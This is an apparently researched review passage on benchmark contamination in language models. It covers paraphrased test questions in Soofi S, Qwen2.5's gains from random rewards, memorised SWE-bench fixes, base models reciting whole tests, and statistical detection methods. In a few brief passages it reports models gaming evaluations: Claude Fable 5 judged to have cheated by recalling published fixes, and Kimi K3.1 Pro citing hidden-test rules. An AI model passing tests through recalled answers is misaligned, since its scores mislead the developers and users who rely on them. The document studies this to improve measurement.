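Memorised test questions could also have given the newer models an advantage, so the researchers tested the models on two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, in two formats. In the usual format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead in this format. They had a large lead when the prompt listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU. Because the questions were the same in both formats, the lead probably came from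 newer models being better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than from memorisation.

Giving all models the same fine-tuning is a sensible way to compare how well developers pre-trained them. It is less useful to someone choosing a model to use as it is, since any task practice the model has already had is part of what they get. The fine-tuning data also covered school subjects and mathematics, not just a question format, so the adjustment removes differences in domain familiarity as well as task exposure. It isn't designed to remove leakage, and a model that has memorised test answers may still reproduce them afterwards.

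### Rephrased GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, the developers of Soofi S, an open German–English language model with about 30 billion parameters, disclosed that they had accidentally trained it on reworded test questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that QA-base, a dataset they created for the later part of pre-training, was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training splits of 25 benchmarks, in English and German. It made up about 0.05% of the data for that stage. The developers meant to expose the model to the format and subject matter of those benchmarks, but not to their test questions.

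One of the 25 was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It has no training split, but the website that distributes it labels its only file "train". The program that built QA-base selected data by that label, so it paraphrased the test questions and translated them into German. Shortly after the release, people looking through the published dataset noticed the test questions. The developers then found the same mistake for three other benchmarks, none of which they had used in their evaluation.

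The model's scores, tracked during training, had shown nothing suspicious. On GPQA-Diamond, a part of GPQA, the score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when QA-base entered the training data. Over the same period, scores rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions, so the 11.1-point rise on GPQA-Diamond looked normal. Some of it may well have been genuine improvement, but measuring how much would require repeating this stage of training without the paraphrased questions.

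Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for all models and published a corrected dataset. They now check each benchmark's original publication to see which part is for training, which should prevent the same mistake. They also screen the final training data for n-gram overlap with their tests, but this would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions. All the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried, combined, removed only 10.9% of their confirmed CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of those for MBPP. The developers of another open family of models, *K2-Horizon* (2026), checked their data with a modified version of Ai2's decon and state that it won't find paraphrased or translated questions. QA-base contained GPQA questions in both forms.

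## Qwen2.5's mathematics gains from random rewards

Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 language models in 2024 but not their training data, so outsiders can't search it for test questions as they can with Olmo 3's. Many researchers tested new training methods on these models because they were openly available and good at mathematics. In 2025, one team found that a Qwen2.5 model gained over 20 points on a standard mathematics test after training that rewarded its answers at random. Another team found that the model could recite about half of the test's problems, and attributed the gain to leakage.

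### Rewards that ignore the answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a kind of post-training for problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the program gives a reward of 1 to each solution with the right final answer and 0 to the rest. Training then makes the rewarded solutions more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the push on each solution depends on its "advantage":

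advantage = (solution's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four solutions earn 1, 0, 1 and 0, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The model becomes more likely to write solutions like the ones with positive advantages and less likely to write the others.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the program's check with increasingly useless rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, on a separate set of problems and tested it on MATH-500, which contains 500 problems from the MATH competition test. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

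| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the model had given most often before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 points |

For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Some of these answers were close to the right one, so the reward could still reinforce mostly sound reasoning. A coin-toss reward can't do this, even with a good model, because the answers it penalises are mostly right, just like the ones it rewards.

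Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally gained little or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers, but rewarding right answers improved the OLMo 2 models considerably. Shao and colleagues concluded that the difference from Qwen2.5 must come at least partly from pre-training.

### Reciting the rest of a problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had trained on the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and checked whether it wrote the remaining 40% word for word, and whether it then gave the right answer. In one example they gave only the first 40%, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, correctly continued with a question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors.

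The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%. AMC, like AIME, is an American mathematics contest.

| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
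| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems came out after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed the text of 39.2% of the problems and answered 41.2% correctly.

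Llama's 3.8% suggests that few problems have endings anyone could guess, so the test is strong evidence that the model had seen about half of the MATH-500 problems. It is weaker evidence that the model had memorised the answers, because a model that had seen the problems without their solutions might do almost as well. For example, once the model has recited the question about 2²⁴, it can work out the answer, since the number is a perfect nth power whenever n divides 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1.

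### Arithmetic problems made after the model

Wu and colleagues next wrote a program, RandomCalculation, to generate arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5 could not have seen. Each problem uses between 1 and 20 additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions to combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes of these numbers.

The number of steps matters because short sums are common on the web. With whole numbers alone, there are only 101² × 4, or about 41,000, one-step problems. With five steps there are at least 101⁶ × 4⁵, or about 10¹⁵, which is about 30 times the 36 trillion tokens in the largest Qwen training corpus. The training data can therefore have included hardly any of the five-step problems.

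The answers are often long decimals, and a reward for exact answers would almost always be 0. The researchers therefore gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the right answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1),

with a tiny number added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. If the right answer is 200, an answer of 200.4 earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.001 = 0.799, and an answer of 210 earns 1 − 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.475.

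Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on another 300, in separate runs for five-step and ten-step problems. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small gains on five-step problems, which the researchers attributed to the model learning the answer format. These gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. With inverted rewards, which are high for wrong answers and low for right ones, performance quickly collapsed.

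The collapse does little to explain the puzzle on MATH-500, because inverted rewards contain as much information about the right answer as correct ones and train the model to avoid it. The result for random rewards is more relevant, and Wu and colleagues concluded from it that leakage, not mathematical strength, had produced the gains on MATH-500. But the two benchmarks differ in more than exposure during pre-training. MATH-500 has contest problems in words, usually with short answers, while RandomCalculation has long calculations with awkward decimals, so a method that works well on the first may not help on the second.

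### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues had a different explanation, that random rewards strengthen something the model already does. Before the training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model had no way to run this code and simply wrote down what it expected the output to be. Even so, it got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the latter, which doesn't fit the overall score of 49.4%.)

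During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it, this change alone would have raised the score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%. That increase of about 10 points would be nearly half of the 21.4-point gain, although the model may already have been using code on the easier problems.

Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. They then tried rewarding only answers without code. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the whole explanation. They present writing code as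 one example of a useful habit and mention avoiding repeated text as another.

It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a habit, since they push each solution up as often as down. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. Under random rewards, tokens that move above this range are pushed down on average, and those that move below it are pushed up. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it can only be corrected upwards, whereas a token at 0.5 can be corrected in both directions. Over time, tokens the model was already confident about become more likely.

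Wu and colleagues use this to explain how the model comes to produce memorised answers. But a model can be just as confident when using a method it has mastered as when reciting a text it has memorised. On the ten-step sums, Qwen's typical token probability was around 0.5. Random rewards may therefore have failed there because the model's confidence was low, and the difficulty of the sums is enough to explain that.

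Clipping may not explain the gains. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Scores sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable gain without it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues report that with random rewards GRPO can considerably raise or lower a model's score, while simpler algorithms leave it about the same.

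Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models suffer less from misplaced rewards. If n of a model's G solutions are right, correct rewards would supply n(G − n) ÷ G units of push towards right answers. Rewards assigned by coin toss lose all of this on average, which is 4 units when 8 of 16 solutions are right and 1.75 when 14 are. The formula helps explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less, but not why they rise, because on average the coin toss gives no model any push towards right answers.

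### Why memory and habit can both be at work

Results on two AIME contests fit the leakage explanation. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points on the 2024 contest, part of which it could recite. On the 2025 contest, which took place after its training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, each contest has only 30 problems, so the gap between 10.2 and 4.5 points is less than two problems.

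Two other observations are hard to explain by memorised answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers, and therefore the answers, in familiar problems. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training with uninformative or wrong rewards changed scores most on MATH-500 and Minerva Math. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of hardly any Minerva Math problems. Either the model had seen these problems without being able to recite them, or much of the gain didn't depend on having seen them.

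The two accounts also overlap. When Shao and colleagues retold familiar problems as different stories, the model stopped writing code, so the habit seems to depend on familiar wording. Wu and colleagues found working Python in some of the answers to shortened problems, and suspect that the training data contained benchmark problems with detailed solutions. The coding habit may therefore come partly from worked solutions to the test problems themselves. Random rewards could then bring out a memorised solution to one problem and a general method for another. Nobody has measured how much of the 21.4-point gain comes from each. Only Alibaba has the data needed to find out by retraining Qwen2.5 without MATH-500 and its near copies.

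### Later models and other families

Wu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) all reproduced the original gains from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last of these drew each reward at random between 0 and 1. The gains seem to depend on training on mathematics. According to a summary in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the same model improved little on MATH when the random rewards went to answers in ordinary conversations.

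Yan and colleagues repeated the partial-problem test and found similar signs of memorisation in the later Qwen3-8B, but none in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2. They also identified units in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that seemed to trigger the retrieval of stored answers. They could raise or lower the model's score on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening these units.

This is good evidence that the units matter for the gain, but weaker evidence that the gain comes from memory. Yan and colleagues counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, but a problem the model had learned to solve would also meet that condition. Their comparison with LiveMathBench is more convincing. The small gain there came from the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, which suggests that the model had only learned to format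 its answers properly.

The claim that only Qwen models benefit is in more doubt. Chen and colleagues found gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Neither is a clean counterexample. The Qwen team also made QwQ, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 show contamination on MATH-500. Their results show that exposure alone isn't sufficient for large gains, since the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they also suspect of contamination, improved little.

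*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that exposure isn't necessary for these gains either. It sorts model-task pairs by how often the model can already solve the task within several attempts, and finds that this prior skill predicts the gains better than contamination does. Both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 were already strong on some uncontaminated tasks, including two parts of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test.

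Mao and colleagues have the strongest evidence that random rewards can help on unexposed problems. They took versions of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, and trained each for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They then tested it on others of the same kind:

| Version of OLMo 2 | Accuracy at the start | Average gain, random rewards |
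|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | 4.3 points |
| After 5 billion tokens of midtraining | 13.5% | 26.8 points |

The 26.8-point gain came mainly from four of the eight runs, which reached between 59.0% and 77.5%. If the problems were new, recalled answers can't explain the gain, so the model's existing skill or its ability to follow the format must have contributed.

In another experiment, they replaced the training problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. In the best of 32 runs, a later version of OLMo 2 rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, its accuracy never rose above 23%. In some runs, a request to do mathematics and random rewards were apparently enough to bring out an ability the model already had.

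These results rule out leakage of test items as a general explanation, but not exposure to similar problems. The large gains appeared only in midtraining, when the developers had added data chosen for particular tasks, so OLMo 2 could have been trained on many similar problems by then. Mao and colleagues accept this, and regard applying a familiar procedure to a new problem as genuine generalisation.

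The evidence for OLMo 3 is mixed. Mao and colleagues found large gains on generated arithmetic late in the model's midtraining, while *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reports that OLMo 3's scores did not rise. The studies used different tests and training problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of the gains as an open question and notes that they largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

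### Checking a gain from a new training method

Suppose a researcher invents a training method that needs no correct answers and reports that it raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 20 points. Training with random rewards raises the score by 21.4 points, so this result is no evidence that the method's reward teaches the model anything. Training with correct answers raises it by 29.1 points, but the rewards themselves may account for only 7.7 of those points. A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that such large gains need not reflect any real improvement in capability.

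The starting score also needs checking. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat template, which they never saw in pre-training. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the score the original model gets with a good prompt.

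The method also has to work on problems that the base model hasn't seen. Generated problems are plentiful but often narrow, and they may suit some methods better than others. New contest problems are closer to what most researchers want to measure, but few exist. Using both reduces the chance that the result depends on an odd feature of one test.

Testing several base models helps show whether a gain depends on one model's training data. Shao and colleagues tested two published methods this way, one that rewards the model's most common answer and one that trains on a single problem. Both worked well on Qwen2.5 models but often failed on Llama and OLMo. The base models should come from different developers, since two Qwen models probably share much of their training data, and each needs several training runs. Results can also vary widely between versions of the same model. Across the twelve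 midtraining versions of OLMo 2 that Mao and colleagues tested, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

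## Coding and knowledge tests when the training data are undisclosed

Like most developers of leading language models, Alibaba keeps the training data for Qwen2.5 private. Outsiders who want to know whether a model has seen a test must therefore either rely on the developer's account or look for traces of the test in the model's output.

### What developers report about overlap

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the main models of 30 developers. All 30 had published scores on public tests, but only nine had released enough information for readers to judge the overlap between those tests and the training data. Four of the nine, including the developers of OLMo and the coding model StarCoder 2, had released the training data itself. The other five, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 3.1, had published an analysis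 or described how they filtered out test material. The remaining 21, including Anthropic, Google and xAI, had published no usable analysis.

The researchers gave credit for any meaningful disclosure and did not judge the methods behind it. GPT-4 passed, although the same paper describes a case where OpenAI's check failed. OpenAI had reported no contamination on a set of CodeForces problems, but when an outsider later tested GPT-4, it solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems and none of the more recent ones.

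*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may reflect new criteria and the addition of companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Training data was among the least disclosed areas, and reporting of its overlap with tests remained weak.

Some model reports from 2026 do give figures for benchmark overlap, but these are hard to compare. *K2-Horizon* describes a scan of the model's training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. In the part of the data with the highest match rate, 0.026% of documents matched. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check of post-training data against 30 benchmarks, using text overlap, embeddings and a judge model. NVIDIA's team removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data, which matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or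 6.0% of the total. A tiny share of the training data can therefore match a much larger share of a test, so the K2-Horizon rate doesn't show how many test questions were in the data. The K2-Horizon team also removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks in its own results, so anyone testing the model on the other 190 may be using questions that remained in the training data.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report on the model's abilities and risks) included an overlap analysis. Anthropic found that the pre-training corpus contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test that asks about charts from scientific papers. Staff then rewrote 100 items so that the answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that relied on memorised answers should do worse on the new versions. Claude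 Mythos Preview did better on them, as did Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro.

This is good evidence that widespread exposure to the test questions had little effect on the score. But since all three models improved, the rewritten questions were probably slightly easier, which could hide a small amount of leakage. Anthropic also found many images from MMMU-Pro, a test based on exams and textbooks, in the training data. It could not easily rewrite those questions, so it withheld the score.

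### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, in 2024, and most leading developers used it to compare coding models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many of the tasks had faulty tests, and leading models had seen some of the solutions in training.

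Each SWE-bench Verified task comes from one of 12 public Python projects on GitHub, where someone reported a fault and a programmer submitted a fix. The model gets the fault report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix must pass tests hidden from the model, including some that failed before the original fix and others that already passed. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tasks as simple bug fixes in familiar projects. The fault reports, original fixes and hidden tests are all public, so a corpus of web pages and code can easily contain them.

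By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that the task description never mentioned. In a task from the code checker Pylint, for example, they look for a function called "get_annotation". A correct fix that uses another name fails.
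- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. The original fix for one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, had dealt with three faults, but the description covered only one.
- The other seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they can't be passed without inside knowledge, a model that lacks it can score at most 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% two months later, so it must have passed at least 50 of them. This is a reason to suspect memorisation but not proof of it, because OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and a good programmer might sometimes choose the expected name without having seen it.

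### Three models' memories of the fixes

OpenAI then looked for direct evidence of memorisation in its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the target model to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much the target revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked too much information to the target, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

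All three models reproduced something, but the published examples differ in what they prove.

Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID, which names the project and a number from its GitHub history. It reproduced a change to the username rules in Django, a toolkit for building websites, including the new pattern and the line numbers. This is the strongest example because the prompt contained nothing about the fault. Gemini had almost certainly seen the fix, though it may have learned it from GitHub rather than from the benchmark.

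**GPT-5.2-Chat** received an ID and part of the description, which said that Django shouldn't query its database when the username is missing. The model wrote the two lines that the original fix added, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, but the model put the lines before the code that looks for the username under another field name, instead of after it. This would lock out people who log in with, say, an email address on sites set up that way. The lines still suggest that the model had seen the fix, though a programmer might also think of checking the password.

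Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word from Astropy, an astronomy library. These lines were in Astropy's public code until the original fix deleted them, and GPT-5's question had already described what the fix did. The example shows that Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but not that it had memorised the fix.

OpenAI published only these examples and gave no count of memorised tasks, so they don't show how far memorisation raised any model's score.

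### Knowing a project and knowing the fix

The Astropy example is a case of domain exposure, since the model had seen the project's code. Seeing the fix for a particular task is item exposure. Both can help a model pass, and they are hard to separate, as one of OpenAI's examples shows. In another Django task, the hidden tests require an option called "edit_only" that isn't in the task description. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such an option around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it passed the test. It could have learned this from Django's release notes, which many programmers read, without seeing the fix's code.

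Later versions of a project make the distinction even less clear, because they contain the fixes the project has already accepted. A model developer who removes all SWE-bench pages from the corpus but keeps a recent copy of Django has kept many of the solutions, though without the bug reports.

As with the bird sketches, this familiarity inflates the score only if the score is used to claim that the model can repair software it has never seen. Researchers could measure the effects of item exposure and familiarity with two further tests. Testing on new faults in the same 12 projects, reported after training ended, would rule out item exposure but not familiarity. Testing on faults in private projects would rule out both, although private code may differ in difficulty.

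A columnist in Communications of the ACM points out that models score far lower on SWE-bench-Live, whose tasks are newer than the models' training data, and sees this as a sign of possible contamination. The newer tasks may also be harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much leakage there was.

Anthropic estimated the effect of memorised fixes by re-scoring its models. One program compared every fix the models wrote with the original and estimated the probability of memorisation from signs such as identical comments, or identical code where other solutions would have worked. Another program checked for long stretches of copied comments. Anthropic dropped every task on which any of the models had a suspicious attempt. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two related tests. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank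 by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified the lead had been 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained.

Memorised fixes therefore probably don't explain most of the improvement. But this is another clean-subset comparison, and the programs can only flag a fix that visibly resembles the original. If a model has memorised how a fault was fixed but writes the fix differently, the programs would miss it. Anthropic notes that the results are consistent with Claude Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder tasks.

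Another test requires models to write secure code. The security company Endor Labs judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had cheated on 38 of 200 tasks, almost always by recalling published fixes from its training data.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's probes had found less memorisation there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests let incomplete fixes pass. Such faults can make a benchmark a poor measure of ability even when there is little leakage.

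### Base models that recite whole tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported much more extensive recitation. It studied four public base models, which have not yet gone through post-training, from the Chinese companies Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi.

Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a new question, and the testing program stops the model after it answers. Qin and colleagues removed the stopping rule. A base model then tends to keep writing questions and answers in the same format. If it has never seen the test, it should make them up. The researchers compared what it wrote with all the test questions except those in the prompt. Unlike the test used on Qwen2.5, which supplied the first part of each problem, this method gives the model no part of the items it might recite.

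They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer in one piece. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but allowed no rewording. For HumanEval, a set of 164 problems solved by writing short Python functions, the model had to reproduce the whole reference solution, so a different program that worked just as well did not count.

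Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in their published order, with their solutions. Both it and Xiaomi's model reproduced the misspelling "examble" from the original. The table gives the share of each test that the four models recited. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
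|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

A model probably couldn't produce 158 HumanEval problems and their exact solutions without training on them. But a model can often reproduce WinoGrande sentences it hasn't trained on, because they come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so it can construct one sentence from the other in the prompt. All four models reproduced a similar share of WinoGrande, including the two that reproduced little of the other tests, and the researchers don't count this as evidence of leakage.

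The team also looked for test material in models after post-training. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of computer tasks, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro mentioned rules that seemed to come from the hidden tests while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor. When researchers asked the newer model to list its instructions for a task on four-part choral music, it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task doesn't specify them. This is weaker evidence than a model reciting a test, because an automatic judge counted the cases and a model could guess some of the rules. Harmony textbooks, for example, give typical vocal ranges.

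### Marking every recited item wrong

To find out how much the models' scores depended on recited items, Qin and colleagues calculated an "Anti-Hack" score:

adjusted score = correct answers to items the model did not recite ÷ all items in the test.

The adjusted score counts every recited item as wrong, even if the model answered it correctly. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score falls from 100% to 3.66%, because it recited 158 of the 164 problems and solved the other six. The adjusted score is a lower bound on how well the model would have done without having seen the problems, since ERNIE might still have solved many of the 158.

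The published figures also make it possible to calculate ERNIE's accuracy on the recited and unrecited items separately:

| Test | Original score | Adjusted score | Accuracy on recited items | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.66% | 100% | 100% (six problems) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.60% | 14.20% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.21% | 17.21% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA | 59.15% | 32.81% | 76% | 50% |

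On OpenBookQA, ERNIE was nearly as accurate on the items it had not recited, so the 84-point fall comes almost entirely from the scoring rule. But on GPQA, it was 26 points more accurate on the questions it had recited than on the rest. Its 50% on the rest is close to the 48% to 51% that the other three models scored on the whole test, which suggests that most of its lead came from leakage. These comparisons have the usual weakness of clean subsets, and ERNIE may also have seen items that it did not recite.

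The adjusted score can also be too high if the model has seen items that it does not recite. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but stricter tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE could recite 98.8% of the questions but only 6.1% together with the HumanEval+ solutions. Under the strict rule, which requires both, its score falls only from 84.76% to 78.66%. If reciting the question is enough to count, it falls to 1.22%. The adjusted score is a reliable lower bound only if the search has found every item that the model has seen.

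Averaged over 20 tests, ERNIE drops from 85.17%, the best of the four models, to 68.55%, the worst. DeepSeek's model drops from 77.95% to 76.48%, and about a third of that loss comes from the WinoGrande pairs. The study shows that ERNIE's high average can't be trusted, but not that ERNIE is the weakest of the four, because the new ranking depends on giving no credit for hundreds of easy questions that ERNIE could probably have answered anyway.

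### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

ERNIE recited test questions in their published order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical method that looks for this kind of memory using only the probabilities that the model gives to a text, so the model doesn't need to recite anything.

The order of questions in most test files is arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should have no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. The auditor therefore joins the questions into one long text, gets its probability from the model, and repeats this with the questions shuffled in many different ways. The simplest version computes

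p = (1 + number of shuffled versions more probable than the published one) ÷ (1 + number of shuffled versions).

If the published order beats all 99 shuffled ones, p is 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. An unexposed model would produce a value this low only 1% of the time. This control over false alarms is the method's main advantage.

Very strong evidence would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also divide the test into blocks, 50 in their experiments. For each block they compute

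s = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders.

They then use a t-test to check whether the average of s is above zero. A small preference in most blocks adds up to strong evidence, even if no single block is convincing.

To test the method, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets of up to about 1,000 questions, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set inserted at least 10 times, and sometimes one inserted only twice. When they applied it to four popular public models, they found little evidence of contamination.

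That result doesn't rule out all leakage, because the method can detect a test file that entered the corpus whole, but not questions scattered over many web pages or copied in another order. It can also give a false positive if the published order isn't arbitrary. Reading tests, for example, often group several questions about the same passage, and any competent language model will assign that order a higher probability. The method also gives only one result for a whole test, so it can't identify which items leaked or how much they raised the score.

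### Detecting a single training document

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a document was in its training data. Most methods use the probabilities the model gives to the document's tokens, because training on a text makes it more probable. But a simple or familiar text can be probable even if the model wasn't trained on it. Many studies have compared documents from before and after a model's training cutoff, which differ in topic and style as well as in whether the model could have seen them. On several such benchmarks, programs with no access to the model did better than the published methods.

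Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. They first matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, then tossed a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert into the training data. Ai2 had already published a model trained on the same data in the same order without the inserted documents, so it served as an almost perfect control. For each document they computed

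gain = average log-probability per token in the new model − the same average in the control model,

and then subtracted the gain of the document they had left out from the gain of its inserted partner.

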